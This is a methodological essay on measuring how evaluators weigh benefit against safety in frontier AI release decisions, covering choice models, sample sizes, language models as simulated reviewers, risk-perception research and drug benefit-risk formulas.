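The analysis starts from the random-utility assumption. An evaluator picks the option with the highest utility, which is a systematic value plus a random part that changes from one choice to the next. The random part covers lapses of attention, misreadings and anything the description left out. For a release study, the systematic value is

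V = β_b·b + β_s·s + β_bs·b·s

If the random parts are independent and follow a particular skewed bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), the chance that the evaluator chooses release X over release Y is

P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_X − V_Y))

This is the logit model. A difference of 0 in V gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose V is 4 times the evaluator's overall value on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The multiplier describes consistency, and a less consistent evaluator would have a smaller one. For general against limited release in the invented case, three rules give these predictions:

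| Rule | General | Limited | Difference × 4 | Chance of choosing general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal weights | 0.675 | 0.650 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Multilinear, k_b = 0.10, k_s = 0.40 | 0.415 | 0.561 | −0.585 | 36% |
| Additive, benefit weight 0.30 | 0.545 | 0.690 | −0.58 | 36% |

If 36% of the answers favour general release, the analyst can reject equal-weight adding at this level of consistency. The other two rules predict 35.8% and 35.9%, which are too close to tell apart with any realistic number of answers to this one question.

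Even with the option to hold the model back, an analyst who doesn't know the multiplier can't tell from the choice shares below whether the evaluator is multilinear or additive. The multilinear evaluator chooses general release 27% of the time, limited release 48% and holding 25%. An additive evaluator with a benefit weight of 0.30 chooses them 22%, 38% and 40% of the time, but one with a benefit weight of 0.40 and a multiplier of about 9.5 would produce the same shares as the multilinear evaluator.

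### Crossing the levels

The remedy is to vary the benefit of one release while keeping the other the same, and to do this at more than one level of safety. The percentages below are the chances of choosing the first release, again with a multiplier of 4.

| First release | Second release | Additive, benefit weight 0.30 | Multilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5, *s* = 0 | *b* = 0, *s* = 0.5 | 31% | 35% |
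| *b* = 1, *s* = 0 | *b* = 0, *s* = 0.5 | 45% | 40% |
| *b* = 0.5, *s* = 0.5 | *b* = 0, *s* = 1 | 31% | 48% |
| *b* = 1, *s* = 0.5 | *b* = 0, *s* = 1 | 45% | 65% |

The log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference in V. For the additive evaluator, the extra benefit adds 0.6 to the log-odds in both the top two rows and the bottom two. For the multilinear evaluator, it adds 0.2 in the top two rows and 0.7 in the bottom two, where the first release is safer.

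Comparing only the second and fourth rows is quicker but less reliable, because an additive evaluator who cares more about the step from *s* = 0 to 0.5 than about the step from 0.5 to 1 would also choose the first release more often in the fourth row. Comparing all four rows rules out that explanation.

With enough such choices, the multilinear evaluator's estimated coefficients should be close to 0.4 for benefit, 1.6 for safety and 2.0 for their product. Dividing each coefficient by their sum, 4, removes the multiplier and recovers k_b = 0.10, k_s = 0.40 and an interaction of 0.50.

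Uneven consistency can still look like an interaction. Suppose an evaluator adds benefit and safety with equal weights but finds dangerous releases harder to compare, so that the multiplier is 2 in the top two rows and 4 in the bottom two. The extra benefit then adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the top rows and 1.0 in the bottom rows, and the analyst would report an interaction that doesn't exist. Poor consistency should weaken the effects of both attributes, so the analyst can check whether changes in safety also have less effect among the dangerous releases.

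With more attributes, there are too many combinations to ask about them all. Three levels each of benefit and safety and two levels each of access, competition and certainty make 72 profiles and 2,556 pairs. Software can choose a small set of pairs that estimates the coefficients as precisely as possible, but the researcher has to include the product term in the model the software uses. Otherwise it may choose pairs that estimate the separate effects of benefit and safety precisely but provide almost no information about their interaction.

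### What recent AI experiments estimated

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person made 11 choices between two imaginary AI systems for medicine, lending or education. Each system displayed four of 11 ethical principles, such as "designed to be fair in operation". Privacy had the largest coefficient (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18).

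The study estimated how the weight of the principles varied with country and setting. Non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, counted for more in medicine and less in lending. The study did not estimate interactions between principles, so the results don't show whether harmlessness counts for more when a system is also beneficial. The data might show this, because with four of 11 principles displayed at random, about one profile in nine would have included both beneficence and non-maleficence.

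A British experiment on children's social care comes closer to a release decision because its attributes have numerical levels. The protocol, *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025), describes programs that help social workers decide which referrals to investigate. Each program misses between 0 and 10 fewer at-risk children per 100 referrals, and wrongly investigates between 0 and 10 fewer safe ones. The programs also differ in transparency and in how easily a social worker can overrule them. Participants were to imagine being the council worker who picks the program, according to the registry entry, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025).

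The analysis planned in this protocol includes interactions with trust, age and education, but none between the attributes themselves. The main analysis would therefore assume that sparing safe families from investigation is worth the same whether the program catches two more at-risk children or ten. A later analyst could test that assumption because the design randomly combines the two error rates.

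Some study designs have flaws that later analysis can't fix. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about rules for AI and found that making safety the objective instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Safety and innovation were two levels of one attribute, so no proposal scored high on both or low on both, and estimating the corner contrast requires those cases.

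### Getting enough choices from a few dozen people

A common rule of thumb requires more than 500c/(t·a) participants, where t is the number of choices each person makes, a is the number of options in each choice, and c is the largest number of levels of any attribute. *Preferences for postpartum pelvic floor muscle rehabilitation among pregnant women* credits the rule to Johnson and Orme. To estimate interactions between attributes, c becomes the product of the levels of two attributes. *Patient and Public Acceptance of Digital Technologies in Health Care*, a protocol, uses a stricter version of the rule, and its minimum sample rose from 300 people to at least 1,000 when it allowed for interactions.

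If benefit and safety each have three levels and each evaluator makes 12 choices between two releases, a study needs 63 evaluators under the sample-size rule to estimate the separate effects and 188 to estimate the interaction. Fewer than 188 people in the world may take part in frontier release decisions. If a study can recruit only 30, each would have to make 75 choices to estimate the interaction.

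The logit model gives a similar answer. If the evaluators follow the multilinear rule with a multiplier of 4, an analyst using the four pairs in the last table needs about 2,100 choices for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% level. That is 71 choices from each of 30 evaluators. But there are ways to reduce the number:

- If interviews have already established that *s* = 0.5 is worth half as much as *s* = 1, the second and fourth rows are enough, and about 134 choices will do.
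- If clearer descriptions and more time double the evaluators' consistency, the four-pair design needs about 630 choices instead of 2,100.

Both are probably easier than finding more evaluators. Researchers who study other small professions have accepted some imprecision. *What influences emergency general surgeons' treatment preferences for patients requiring nutritional support?* did not calculate a sample size because the National Health Service had only 4,889 general surgeons, and noted that a little over 100 participants are typically adequate. A study of release decisions is unlikely to recruit that many.

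Seventy choices by one person measure that person's rule well but don't show what rules other people use. The analyst therefore has to calculate the uncertainty of group averages from the number of evaluators, not the number of choices. This matters less if the study includes nearly everyone who makes these decisions at a company, because few people are left to generalise to.

People also don't always repeat their choices. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked Americans which of two written life stories they would prefer for themselves. When the same people saw the same pair four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned to show the first pair again at the end with the positions of the two programs swapped, which would also detect people who always choose the option on the left. A release study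 that takes several sittings should repeat a few pairs in each sitting. The logit model predicts some reversals, since an evaluator with a 36% chance of choosing general release would give the same answer twice only 54% of the time.

### Evaluators who disagree

A mixed logit lets coefficients vary from person to person, whereas a plain logit gives everyone the same ones. The analyst assumes the shape of each coefficient's distribution and estimates its average and spread. For the safety coefficient, the analyst might choose a distribution that allows only positive values, because presumably nobody prefers more hazard. The interaction coefficient should be free to take either sign.

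A latent-class model sorts people into a few groups, each with its own coefficients. Carroll and colleagues found four:

| Group | Share of participants | Coefficient for non-maleficence |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 0.13 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.18 |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.02 |
| Safety conscious | 8% | 2.08 |

The pooled coefficient for non-maleficence was 0.14. If two systems differ only in that one displays non-maleficence and the other displays solidarity (the baseline principle), this coefficient implies that 54% of people would choose the first. The predicted share is 89% among the safety conscious and about 50% among the disengaged.

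Carroll and colleagues suggest that disengaged participants may trust institutions to oversee AI. But random clicking would also tend to produce coefficients near zero, and the only attention check came before the choices began. Repeating some pairs would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Their mixed logit fitted the data worse than the plain logit, and they dropped it. But a mixed logit with no spread in its coefficients is a plain logit, so a correctly estimated one should fit at least about as well. The poor fit probably reflects a problem with the estimation and shouldn't count as evidence that people agreed, particularly since the latent-class model fitted best.

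With 30 evaluators, a group as small as the safety conscious would contain two or three people. Specifying two or three candidate rules in advance and estimating the probability that each evaluator follows each rule is safer than letting the software search for groups.

### Dropping options before weighing them

None of the versions of the logit so far can represent a hard safety limit, because they give every option some chance of being chosen, and enough extra benefit can always raise that chance. A two-stage model first removes any release whose safety is below the evaluator's limit, then applies the logit to the rest.

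Suppose the multilinear evaluator also has a limit at *s* = 0.6, which rules out general release, at 0.35. The evaluator then chooses limited release 66% of the time and holding 34%. If 40% of a group have this limit and the others have none, the group chooses general release 16% of the time, limited release 55% and holding 29%. An analyst who fits a plain logit to those shares could easily conclude that everyone puts somewhat more weight on safety.

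The best way to detect a limit on acceptable hazard is to offer choices that include a hazardous release with enormous benefits. As the benefits grow, evaluators without a limit choose that release more often, while those with a limit keep refusing it. The researcher can also ask before each choice whether either release is unacceptable. If evaluators call a release unacceptable but choose it a few tasks later when its benefits are larger, that is good evidence that their limit is less strict than they said.

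As with ratings, the design needs several low levels of safety to locate each person's limit. The statistical model also has to allow for mistaken choices, because otherwise one careless click on a dangerous release would rule out a limit at that level of safety.

### Language models as substitutes for evaluators

When qualified people are scarce, a researcher may want to have a language model act as a safety reviewer and answer thousands of questions. Recent tests offer some support for using models this way to estimate average preferences, but very little for using them to estimate interactions.

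Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint studies with five language models, giving each simulated respondent the demographics of a real one. The models matched how often people chose each attribute level, but in three of the six studies every model chose a detectably different mix of whole profiles than people did. No model reproduced individual people's choices to the standard set in advance. The models often got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and switching models often changed the estimates by more than sampling error.

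Matching the separate levels isn't enough to estimate an interaction, which depends on how people respond to combinations. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were fairly old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Abdel Haq and colleagues report a more favourable result with GPT-5.4. Its choices between life stories predicted a person's choice better than another person's choices did, and they estimate that it matched the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. When it answered without reasoning first, the values it placed on longevity and hardship at work were also within 50% of the human figures. But the order of the stories affected those answers about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. It answered much more consistently than people do, and telling it about a respondent's background and attitudes did not meaningfully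 improve the match.

Other tests find similar biases. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that every model tested favored either "option A" or "option B", whatever the options were. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time with letter labels and 54% with symbols. Showing every pair in both orders removes much of this bias. It doesn't remove disagreement between models, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that this disagreement mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

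A language model may be more useful for extending a real evaluator's answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 28 of a patient's choices between cancer treatments and had it predict 20 others. It predicted about 70% of them correctly, although the "patients" were synthetic, generated from real responses. For a release study, the natural comparison would be a logit fitted to the same choices, which would have a known formula.

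The study is about decisions made by the companies that build the leading language models, and those companies' published safety policies are probably in the models' training data. A simulated reviewer that refuses every hazardous release may therefore be repeating those policies. Simulated answers are still useful for piloting, for example to find confusing wording.

### Hypothetical and real choices

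Reviewers can refuse a hypothetical release without drawing customer complaints, letting a competitor get ahead, or wasting a year of a colleague's work. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that economists have consistently found that people overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, with some evidence that they do so more for public goods. He also cites a study of immigration decisions in which attributes had similar effects in an experiment and in real life. Neither finding establishes whether safety reviewers would make the same choices in real releases as in hypothetical ones.

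Evaluators may refuse more often than they would at work, because caution looks good and they lose nothing by refusing, or they may accept more hazard, because no real person will be hurt. Their choices between two imaginary releases are probably more trustworthy than their rate of refusals, since they give up nothing real whichever release they pick.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons cannot compare his survey with real choices, because most members of the public will never buy software for a social services department. Release evaluators do make real choices, so a researcher could ask each of them to score the options for benefit and safety before a decision meeting. The researcher could then use each evaluator's fitted rule to predict the choice and compare the prediction with the actual decision. Ten decisions are far too few to estimate an interaction, but they can reveal a large bias. If the fitted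 rule gives holding a 40% chance each time and the decisions are independent, the chance that the company never holds in ten decisions is 0.6%.

The experiment's results could also differ from real decisions because an executive makes the final decision, as at OpenAI. Ten real releases might then reflect the executive's rule, while the experiment measured the rule the reviewers use.

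## What studies of risk and benefit judgements have found

No published study appears to have estimated how the people who decide on frontier releases combine benefits with hazards. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of how risky and useful people think AI is, older research on other dangerous technologies, and experiments with gambles.

### AI scenarios rated by experts and the public

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. Each person rated 15 of 71 short predictions for the next ten years, such as AI carrying out medical diagnoses or criminals misusing AI. They judged how likely each prediction was, how much risk it posed to them personally,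 how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall if it came true.

Brauner and colleagues put the answers on a scale from −100 to +100 and used regression to predict overall value from risk and benefit. Risk had about half the weight of benefit for the public and about a third for the experts. These weights come from comparing people, so they show whether someone who sees more risk in AI than others do also values it less. The weights change a good deal in an appendix that compares scenarios instead, to show whether the riskier ones are valued less.

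| | Value lost per 10 points of risk | Value gained per 10 points of benefit | Risk's weight as a share of benefit's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, comparing people | 3.6 | 7.0 | 0.51 |
| Experts, comparing people | 2.0 | 6.2 | 0.31 |
| Public, comparing scenarios | 5.0 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Experts, comparing scenarios | 4.8 | 8.0 | 0.61 |

A release decision compares options, so the lower two rows are more relevant. In those rows, the experts give risk nearly the same weight as the public does.

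Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public, but they tested only whether experts value AI more at the same levels of risk and benefit, not whether experts give risk less weight. The standard errors they report allow a rough test of the weights. Across people, the gap between the experts' and the public's risk weights is 0.166 (standard error about 0.066), so it is probably real. Across scenarios, the gap is 0.021 (standard error about 0.06), which is no evidence of a difference.

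The risk question also doesn't match the value question very well. Experts gave "AI destroys humanity" a risk of 31, far below the 78 they gave to misuse by criminals, presumably because they thought it very unlikely. But for the value question they had to assume that it happens, and they rated it −81. So the risk rating seems to include likelihood while the value rating leaves it out. This probably weakens the measured effect of risk for unlikely catastrophes, which are the hazards that matter most for frontier models.

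### Why these weights do not show that people add

None of these regressions includes a product of risk and benefit, so none tests for an interaction. An additive regression gives each attribute a single weight, whatever rule people follow.

When the multilinear evaluator with k_b = 0.10 and k_s = 0.40 rates a factorial set of releases, an additive regression on its ratings gives benefit a weight of 0.35 and safety a weight of 0.65. Benefit's weight rises to 0.475 if the set contains only the safer half of the range, from *s* = 0.5 to 1, and falls to 0.225 if it contains only the more hazardous half. The evaluator is the same in each case, but an analyst who saw only one of these sets could report the weight from that set as a measure of how much the evaluator cares about benefit.

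A close fit doesn't show that people add risk and benefit either. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the public sample alone, reports that risk and benefit explain 96.4% of the variance in value across the 71 scenarios. That is a correlation of 0.98, but Anderson found correlations of that size between additive models and results that were clearly not additive. The percentage also describes averages of roughly 230 ratings per scenario, which could hide people who use quite different rules.

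The scenarios are poorly suited to detecting an interaction between risk and benefit, which correlate at about −0.5 across them. The corner contrast requires a scenario that experts considered both safe and clearly useless, but the set has none. Among the scenarios that experts rated below the midpoint for risk, the lowest benefit rating is −4.5.

Experts valued two surveillance scenarios much lower than their weights for risk and benefit predict. They gave "AI knows everything about me" −63 against a predicted −36, and AI supervising our private life −67 against a predicted −41. An interaction that lowered the value of every risky scenario could explain these gaps, but not the rating for AI deciding on hiring and firing, which is also risky and of middling benefit yet scored higher than predicted (−22 against −36). Perhaps experts object to surveillance for reasons that neither rating captures.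 The gaps could also be noise, since only about 25 experts rated each scenario and the public's ratings of both surveillance scenarios are within about 2 points of the prediction.

Brauner and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can add the missing product term (risk multiplied by benefit) to the analysis, but the result would depend heavily on the few scenarios that combine high risk with high benefit.

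### Support for use and support for regulation

Benefit may also matter more for some questions than for others. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports 2021 surveys of 3,524 US adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course. The surveys covered AI in general and six uses, including medical diagnosis and autonomous weapons, each briefly described with a possible benefit and a concern. People said how much they and society would benefit, whether they wanted AI to be used in that role, whether it should be carefully managed, and whether the government should regulate it.

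The US adults who saw more benefit in AI were much more willing to see it used, but perceived benefit had far less effect on their views about its management and regulation. The students, whom O'Shaughnessy and colleagues treat as experts, showed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did, and their support for its use was 1.17 points higher, but their support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points.

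An evaluator might let a large benefit count towards releasing a model and still demand the same safeguards. Asking only "Would you release this?" would miss that, but a question about which safeguards the evaluator would require is easy to add. The survey can't show which rule people use to combine benefit and hazard, because nobody rated the hazard separately. It also relies on the assumption that perceived benefit causes support for use, when people who already like AI may simply report more benefit.

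Surveys that ask for an overall balance are even weaker evidence of the rule people use to combine benefits and risks, since several rules can lead to the same verdict. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 87% of 4,260 AI researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey.

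### Starr's third power

Attempts to find a formula for acceptable risk go back to 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr published "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" in *Science*. Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance by trial and error, and that statistics on existing activities would reveal it. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit in dollars, using what people spend on an activity or what it adds to their income. He concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, and that they accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than involuntary ones.

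Under a third-power law, doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable. In symbols, an activity with benefit B and risk R is acceptable if

R ≤ c·B³

where c is a constant. Like other yes-or-no standards, this one can be written as a ratio or as a difference, so even an exact curve would not show whether people add or multiply.

The curve itself is also doubtful. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found the results far too sensitive to the assumptions and the handling of the data. In a hypothetical case where one activity is 64 times as risky as another and brings 4 times the benefit, the exponent is 3, because 4³ = 64. If a different accounting method puts the benefit at 8 times, the exponent drops to 2.

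In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues questioned whether existing risks are a good guide to what people will accept. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies such as nuclear power, handguns and bicycles. The respondents thought most of the current risks were too high. Their ratings of current risk had little systematic relation to benefit, but they considered higher risks acceptable for the more beneficial activities.

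That last result is evidence that people trade risk against benefit, because people with one fixed limit would have accepted the same risk in every case. It doesn't show what form the trade-off takes. The participants were also private citizens, who had no published safety policy to uphold.

### Multiplying and adding in gambles

The best-known evidence that people multiply comes from gambles. In 1970 Anderson and James Shanteau asked people to judge how much various bets were worth to them, analysed the ratings by functional measurement, and found that people multiplied probability by value. If people multiply, raising the prize from $1 to $5 should matter four times as much at an 80% chance of winning as at a 20% chance, and a plot of the ratings should show lines that fan out.

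Multiplying a prize by its probability is like combining the severity of a harm with its likelihood to estimate risk, so it is not evidence that evaluators multiply benefit by safety. Under the theory behind these experiments, people then add the parts of a bet together, counting losses against gains. If evaluators treat a release as this kind of bet, the experiments suggest that they add benefit and hazard, unless the harm would also destroy the benefit.

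Experiments have supported the adding rule less well than the multiplying rule. Shanteau later found that people valued a bet with two possible prizes at less than the sum of the values they gave its parts. Because these bets combined two prizes rather than a benefit and a hazard, they provide little direct evidence about release decisions, but the result is a reason to test whether people add benefits and hazards rather than assume that they do.

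### One judgement changes the other

All these rules treat benefit and hazard as separate judgements, but people often don't keep them separate. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic showed in 1994 that people who judge a technology to be high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and that this is linked to their overall evaluation of it. In reality, riskier technologies probably tend to be more beneficial, because few people would put up with a technology that was both dangerous and useless.

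In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a general feeling of liking or disliking it, which they called the affect heuristic. They gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high also tended to judge the risk as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risk. In a separate experiment, time pressure strengthened the inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit.

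The heuristic suggests that respondents in the survey by Brauner and colleagues may not have combined risk and benefit at all. Their value ratings may measure how much they like AI, and their risk and benefit ratings may be two noisier measures of the same liking. Even then, a regression would assign a weight to each. If the risk ratings had twice as much random variance as the benefit ratings, benefit would get twice the weight of risk, which is about what the public data show.

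If this interpretation is right, the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the product of their correlations with value, which can be checked against the published correlations.

| | Risk with value | Benefit with value | Predicted risk with benefit | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, comparing people | −0.749 | 0.869 | −0.651 | −0.639 |
| Experts, comparing people | −0.418 | 0.712 | −0.298 | −0.295 |
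| Public, comparing scenarios | −0.800 | 0.904 | −0.723 | −0.524 |
| Experts, comparing scenarios | −0.754 | 0.903 | −0.681 | −0.534 |

The prediction is almost exact across people in both groups, so the "half" and "third" may reflect how noisy the two ratings are rather than a trade-off. The prediction fails across scenarios, where risk and benefit are less closely related than they would be if both came from a single feeling, so people do seem to combine two partly separate judgements there. This is a rough check on summary figures, and the experts' correlations are imprecise, but it is another reason to prefer the scenario weights.

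### How this can create or hide an interaction

Suppose an evaluator adds benefit and safety with equal weights, but a very beneficial release also seems safer than its description warrants. If high benefit raises judged safety by 0.2 at every level of hazard, the overall value is

0.5·b + 0.5·(s + 0.2·b) = 0.6·b + 0.5·s

There is still no interaction. The analyst overestimates the weight on benefit but correctly concludes that the evaluator adds.

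A problem arises when the effect of benefit on judged safety depends on the hazard. For example, high benefit might raise judged safety from 0.8 to 1.0 when the safety evidence is good, but have no effect when a release is plainly dangerous (*s* = 0). On a 100-point scale, the dangerous release scores 0 with low benefit and 50 with high benefit, while the safer one scores 40 and 100. The corner contrast is 100 − 50 − 40 + 0 = 10, which an analyst would interpret as an interaction even though the person only adds safety and benefit.

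The opposite pattern can hide a real interaction. For the multilinear evaluator, the true contrast between the corners is 50 points. If high benefit makes the most hazardous release seem to have a safety of 0.4 instead of 0, its rating rises from 10 to 46. The safest release's rating stays at 100 because it can't seem any safer. The contrast falls to 100 − 46 − 40 + 0 = 14, which a small study could easily miss.

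A factorial design is the main protection, provided the analysis uses the levels stated in the dossiers instead of the evaluators' own ratings. The design removes the correlation between the descriptions of risk and benefit, but one description may still affect how evaluators read the other.

To measure what remains, the researcher can randomly assign some evaluators to read the same dossiers and rate only the hazard. These people never give an overall verdict, so they have none to justify. There are three results to look for:

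- If their hazard ratings don't change with the described benefit, the two judgements are separate.
- If the ratings shift by the same amount at every level of hazard, the weights are biased but an additive evaluator will not show a false interaction.
- If the shift varies with the hazard, the researcher can estimate the damage. In the example of the additive evaluator, it is the weight on safety (0.5) times the difference in the shifts (0.2), or 10 points out of 100.

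Splitting a group of only 30 evaluators leaves few people in each part, so asking everyone for hazard ratings at the end may be the best available alternative. Evaluators should have plenty of time with either method.

Hazard ratings needn't shift in the direction that Finucane and colleagues found, because some reviewers will take a model's great skill at repair as a sign that it is also skilled at attack. If other reviewers' ratings shift the opposite way, the average might not change, so the researcher should look at individual ratings where the data allow it.

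### What carries over to release decisions

The survey weights should not go into a release formula. As shares of the total, the four pairs of weights from Brauner and colleagues put between 58% and 76% on benefit. In the invented case, general release scores higher than limited release when benefit gets more than about 47% of the weight, so all four pairs would lead to the least cautious option. But the survey's risk scale ended at "high risk" for the respondent personally, while *s* = 0 in the invented case means something like publishing the model's weights with no safeguards. The invented case covers a much wider range of risk, so risk should get much more weight there.

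The tendency for one judgement to distort another is more likely to carry over to release decisions, and release reviewers may be especially prone to it. OpenAI's reviewers receive no report on benefits, so they are in much the same position as the people whom Finucane and colleagues told only about risk. They may underrate a model's benefits because its hazard report is alarming, which would make their decisions look stricter than the rule they follow.

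Experts may be less prone to seeing risk and benefit as opposites. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 40.9% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. But in Brauner's study, risk and benefit were about as strongly opposed across scenarios for experts as for the public (−0.53 and −0.52), so a release study should check for this pattern even when its evaluators are specialists.

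Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks also matters here, even if his figure of a thousand doesn't hold up. If a dossier doesn't say who bears the harm, one evaluator may picture customers who chose to use the model and another may picture strangers who didn't. They could then rate the same release very differently while using the same combination rule.

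## From an estimated rule to a release decision

After a study estimates how evaluators combine benefit and hazard, a developer or regulator has to decide how much the estimate should influence the next release decision. That depends partly on how often using a different rule would change the decision. Researchers have measured this in drug assessment, where regulators also approve or refuse products that help some people and harm others.

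### How regulators assess drugs

Drug regulators mostly weigh benefits against risks by discussion, not calculation. The US Food and Drug Administration organises the discussion with a table that covers the disease, the existing treatments, the new drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. The European Medicines Agency's methodology project concluded that any quantitative method needs a qualitative framework first, and that the framework alone may be enough for simpler decisions.

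The project found three quantitative approaches comprehensive enough to express the whole balance as a number: Bayesian statistics, decision trees and related diagrams, and multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option on several criteria and combines the scores. The project did not settle whether that number should be a difference or a ratio, and neither does Anthropic's promise that benefits will exceed costs.

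*A quantitative approach to benefit-risk assessment of medicines* (Mussen, Salek and Walker, 2007) presents a version of multi-criteria decision analysis for regulators and drug companies. It has ten benefit criteria and ten risk criteria, each with a fixed scale. Assessors score the drugs on every criterion, set swing weights, and vary the inputs to see how much the result depends on them. The total is a weighted sum, so this is the additive rule with twenty attributes instead of two. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* advises assessors to choose the outcomes before the analysis, which would also stop a developer from picking the benefits that favour a release.

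Saint-Hilary, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *A novel measure of drug benefit–risk assessment based on Scale Loss Score*, object that a weighted sum can favour a useless drug. In their example, a quarter of the weight is on benefit. A drug that helps nobody and harms 9% of patients then scores 0.6825, while one that helps 30% and harms 20% scores 0.6750. They propose two principles:

- Assessors should never recommend a drug that is ineffective or extremely unsafe.
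- For a given gain in benefit, assessors should tolerate a larger increase in risk when the benefit is small than when it is already large.

Their Scale Loss Score follows both principles. For one benefit and one risk, it is

loss = (1/b)^w + (1/s)^(1 − w)

where w is the weight on benefit and a lower loss is better. If either score is 0, the loss is infinite. The formula is still a sum of a benefit term and a safety term, so it contains no interaction. It differs from an ordinary weighted sum because each term rises more and more steeply as its score approaches zero.

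In the invented case, holding a model back has a benefit score of 0, so its loss would be infinite and it could never be chosen. Saint-Hilary and colleagues similarly warn that their formula for drugs heavily penalises giving no treatment, even when every available drug does more harm than good. They say the weighted sum may be more reliable in such cases.

Saint-Hilary and colleagues also compare the two formulas, the weighted sum and the Scale Loss Score, with a regulatory decision on the antibiotic telithromycin. After reports of liver failure, fainting and visual problems, the FDA removed two of the drug's approved uses, including acute bacterial sinusitis. IMI-PROTECT's *MCDA (Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis)* reports that the European project tested the method on telithromycin and four other drugs. Using the project's data and weights, Saint-Hilary and colleagues estimated the probability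 that telithromycin was better than its competitors for sinusitis at 71% under the weighted sum and 55% under the Scale Loss Score.

They think 55% fits the regulators' concerns better. But it still slightly favours a use that the FDA removed, so neither formula reproduces the decision. Part of the gap comes from converting the weights from one formula to the other. Without the conversion, the Scale Loss Score gives 62%.

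A formula that penalises scores near zero this steeply is also very sensitive to where the analyst puts the bottom of the scale. About 1.1% of pneumonia patients and 1.3% of sinusitis patients on telithromycin had visual side effects. These similar rates scored 0.89 and 0.36 because the worst level on the scale was 10% for pneumonia and 2% for sinusitis.

### One trial under four rules

*A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov, 2022) applied four rules to a trial that compared two antidepressants, fluoxetine and venlafaxine, with placebo. The rules were a weighted sum, a weighted product, the multilinear rule and the Scale Loss Score. On fluoxetine, 45 of 100 patients responded, compared with 37 of 101 on placebo. But 22 of 102 patients on fluoxetine had nausea, compared with 8 of 102 on placebo. The other two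 risks were insomnia and anxiety.

To compare the rules fairly, the weights must represent the same priorities under each one. Menzies and colleagues chose weights so that, with two criteria, all the rules trade benefit for risk at the same rate when both scores are 0.5. The product then uses the same weights as the weighted sum, while a weight of 0.25 becomes about 0.30 in the Scale Loss Score. For the multilinear rule, they fixed the total weight on interactions at 0.2, and with four criteria the match is only approximate.

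They then drew 100,000 plausible sets of response and side-effect rates and counted how often fluoxetine scored better than placebo.

| Weights | Weighted sum | Product | Multilinear | Scale Loss Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all four criteria | 7.2% | 37.0% | 9.1% | 47.3% |
| Most on benefit (58%) | 66.9% | 80.4% | 66.3% | 81.4% |
| Safety first (18% on benefit) | 2.1% | 18.5% | 3.0% | 30.1% |

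Menzies and colleagues recommend one treatment over another only if the probability that it is better exceeds 80%. With equal weights, they recommend placebo under the weighted sum, which gives it a 92.8% probability of being better, but make no recommendation under the product or the Scale Loss Score. With most of the weight on benefit, they make no recommendation under the weighted sum but recommend fluoxetine under the other two.

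So changing the rule can change the recommendation, but in this comparison it never leads to recommending one treatment instead of the other. The results for fluoxetine are also very close to the cut-off. At a cut-off of 82%, none of the four rules would lead to a recommendation when most of the weight is on benefit. The weights affect the results more than the rule does. Moving most of the weight to benefit raises the weighted sum's figure by 60 percentage points, while the largest gap between rules with the same weights is 40 points.

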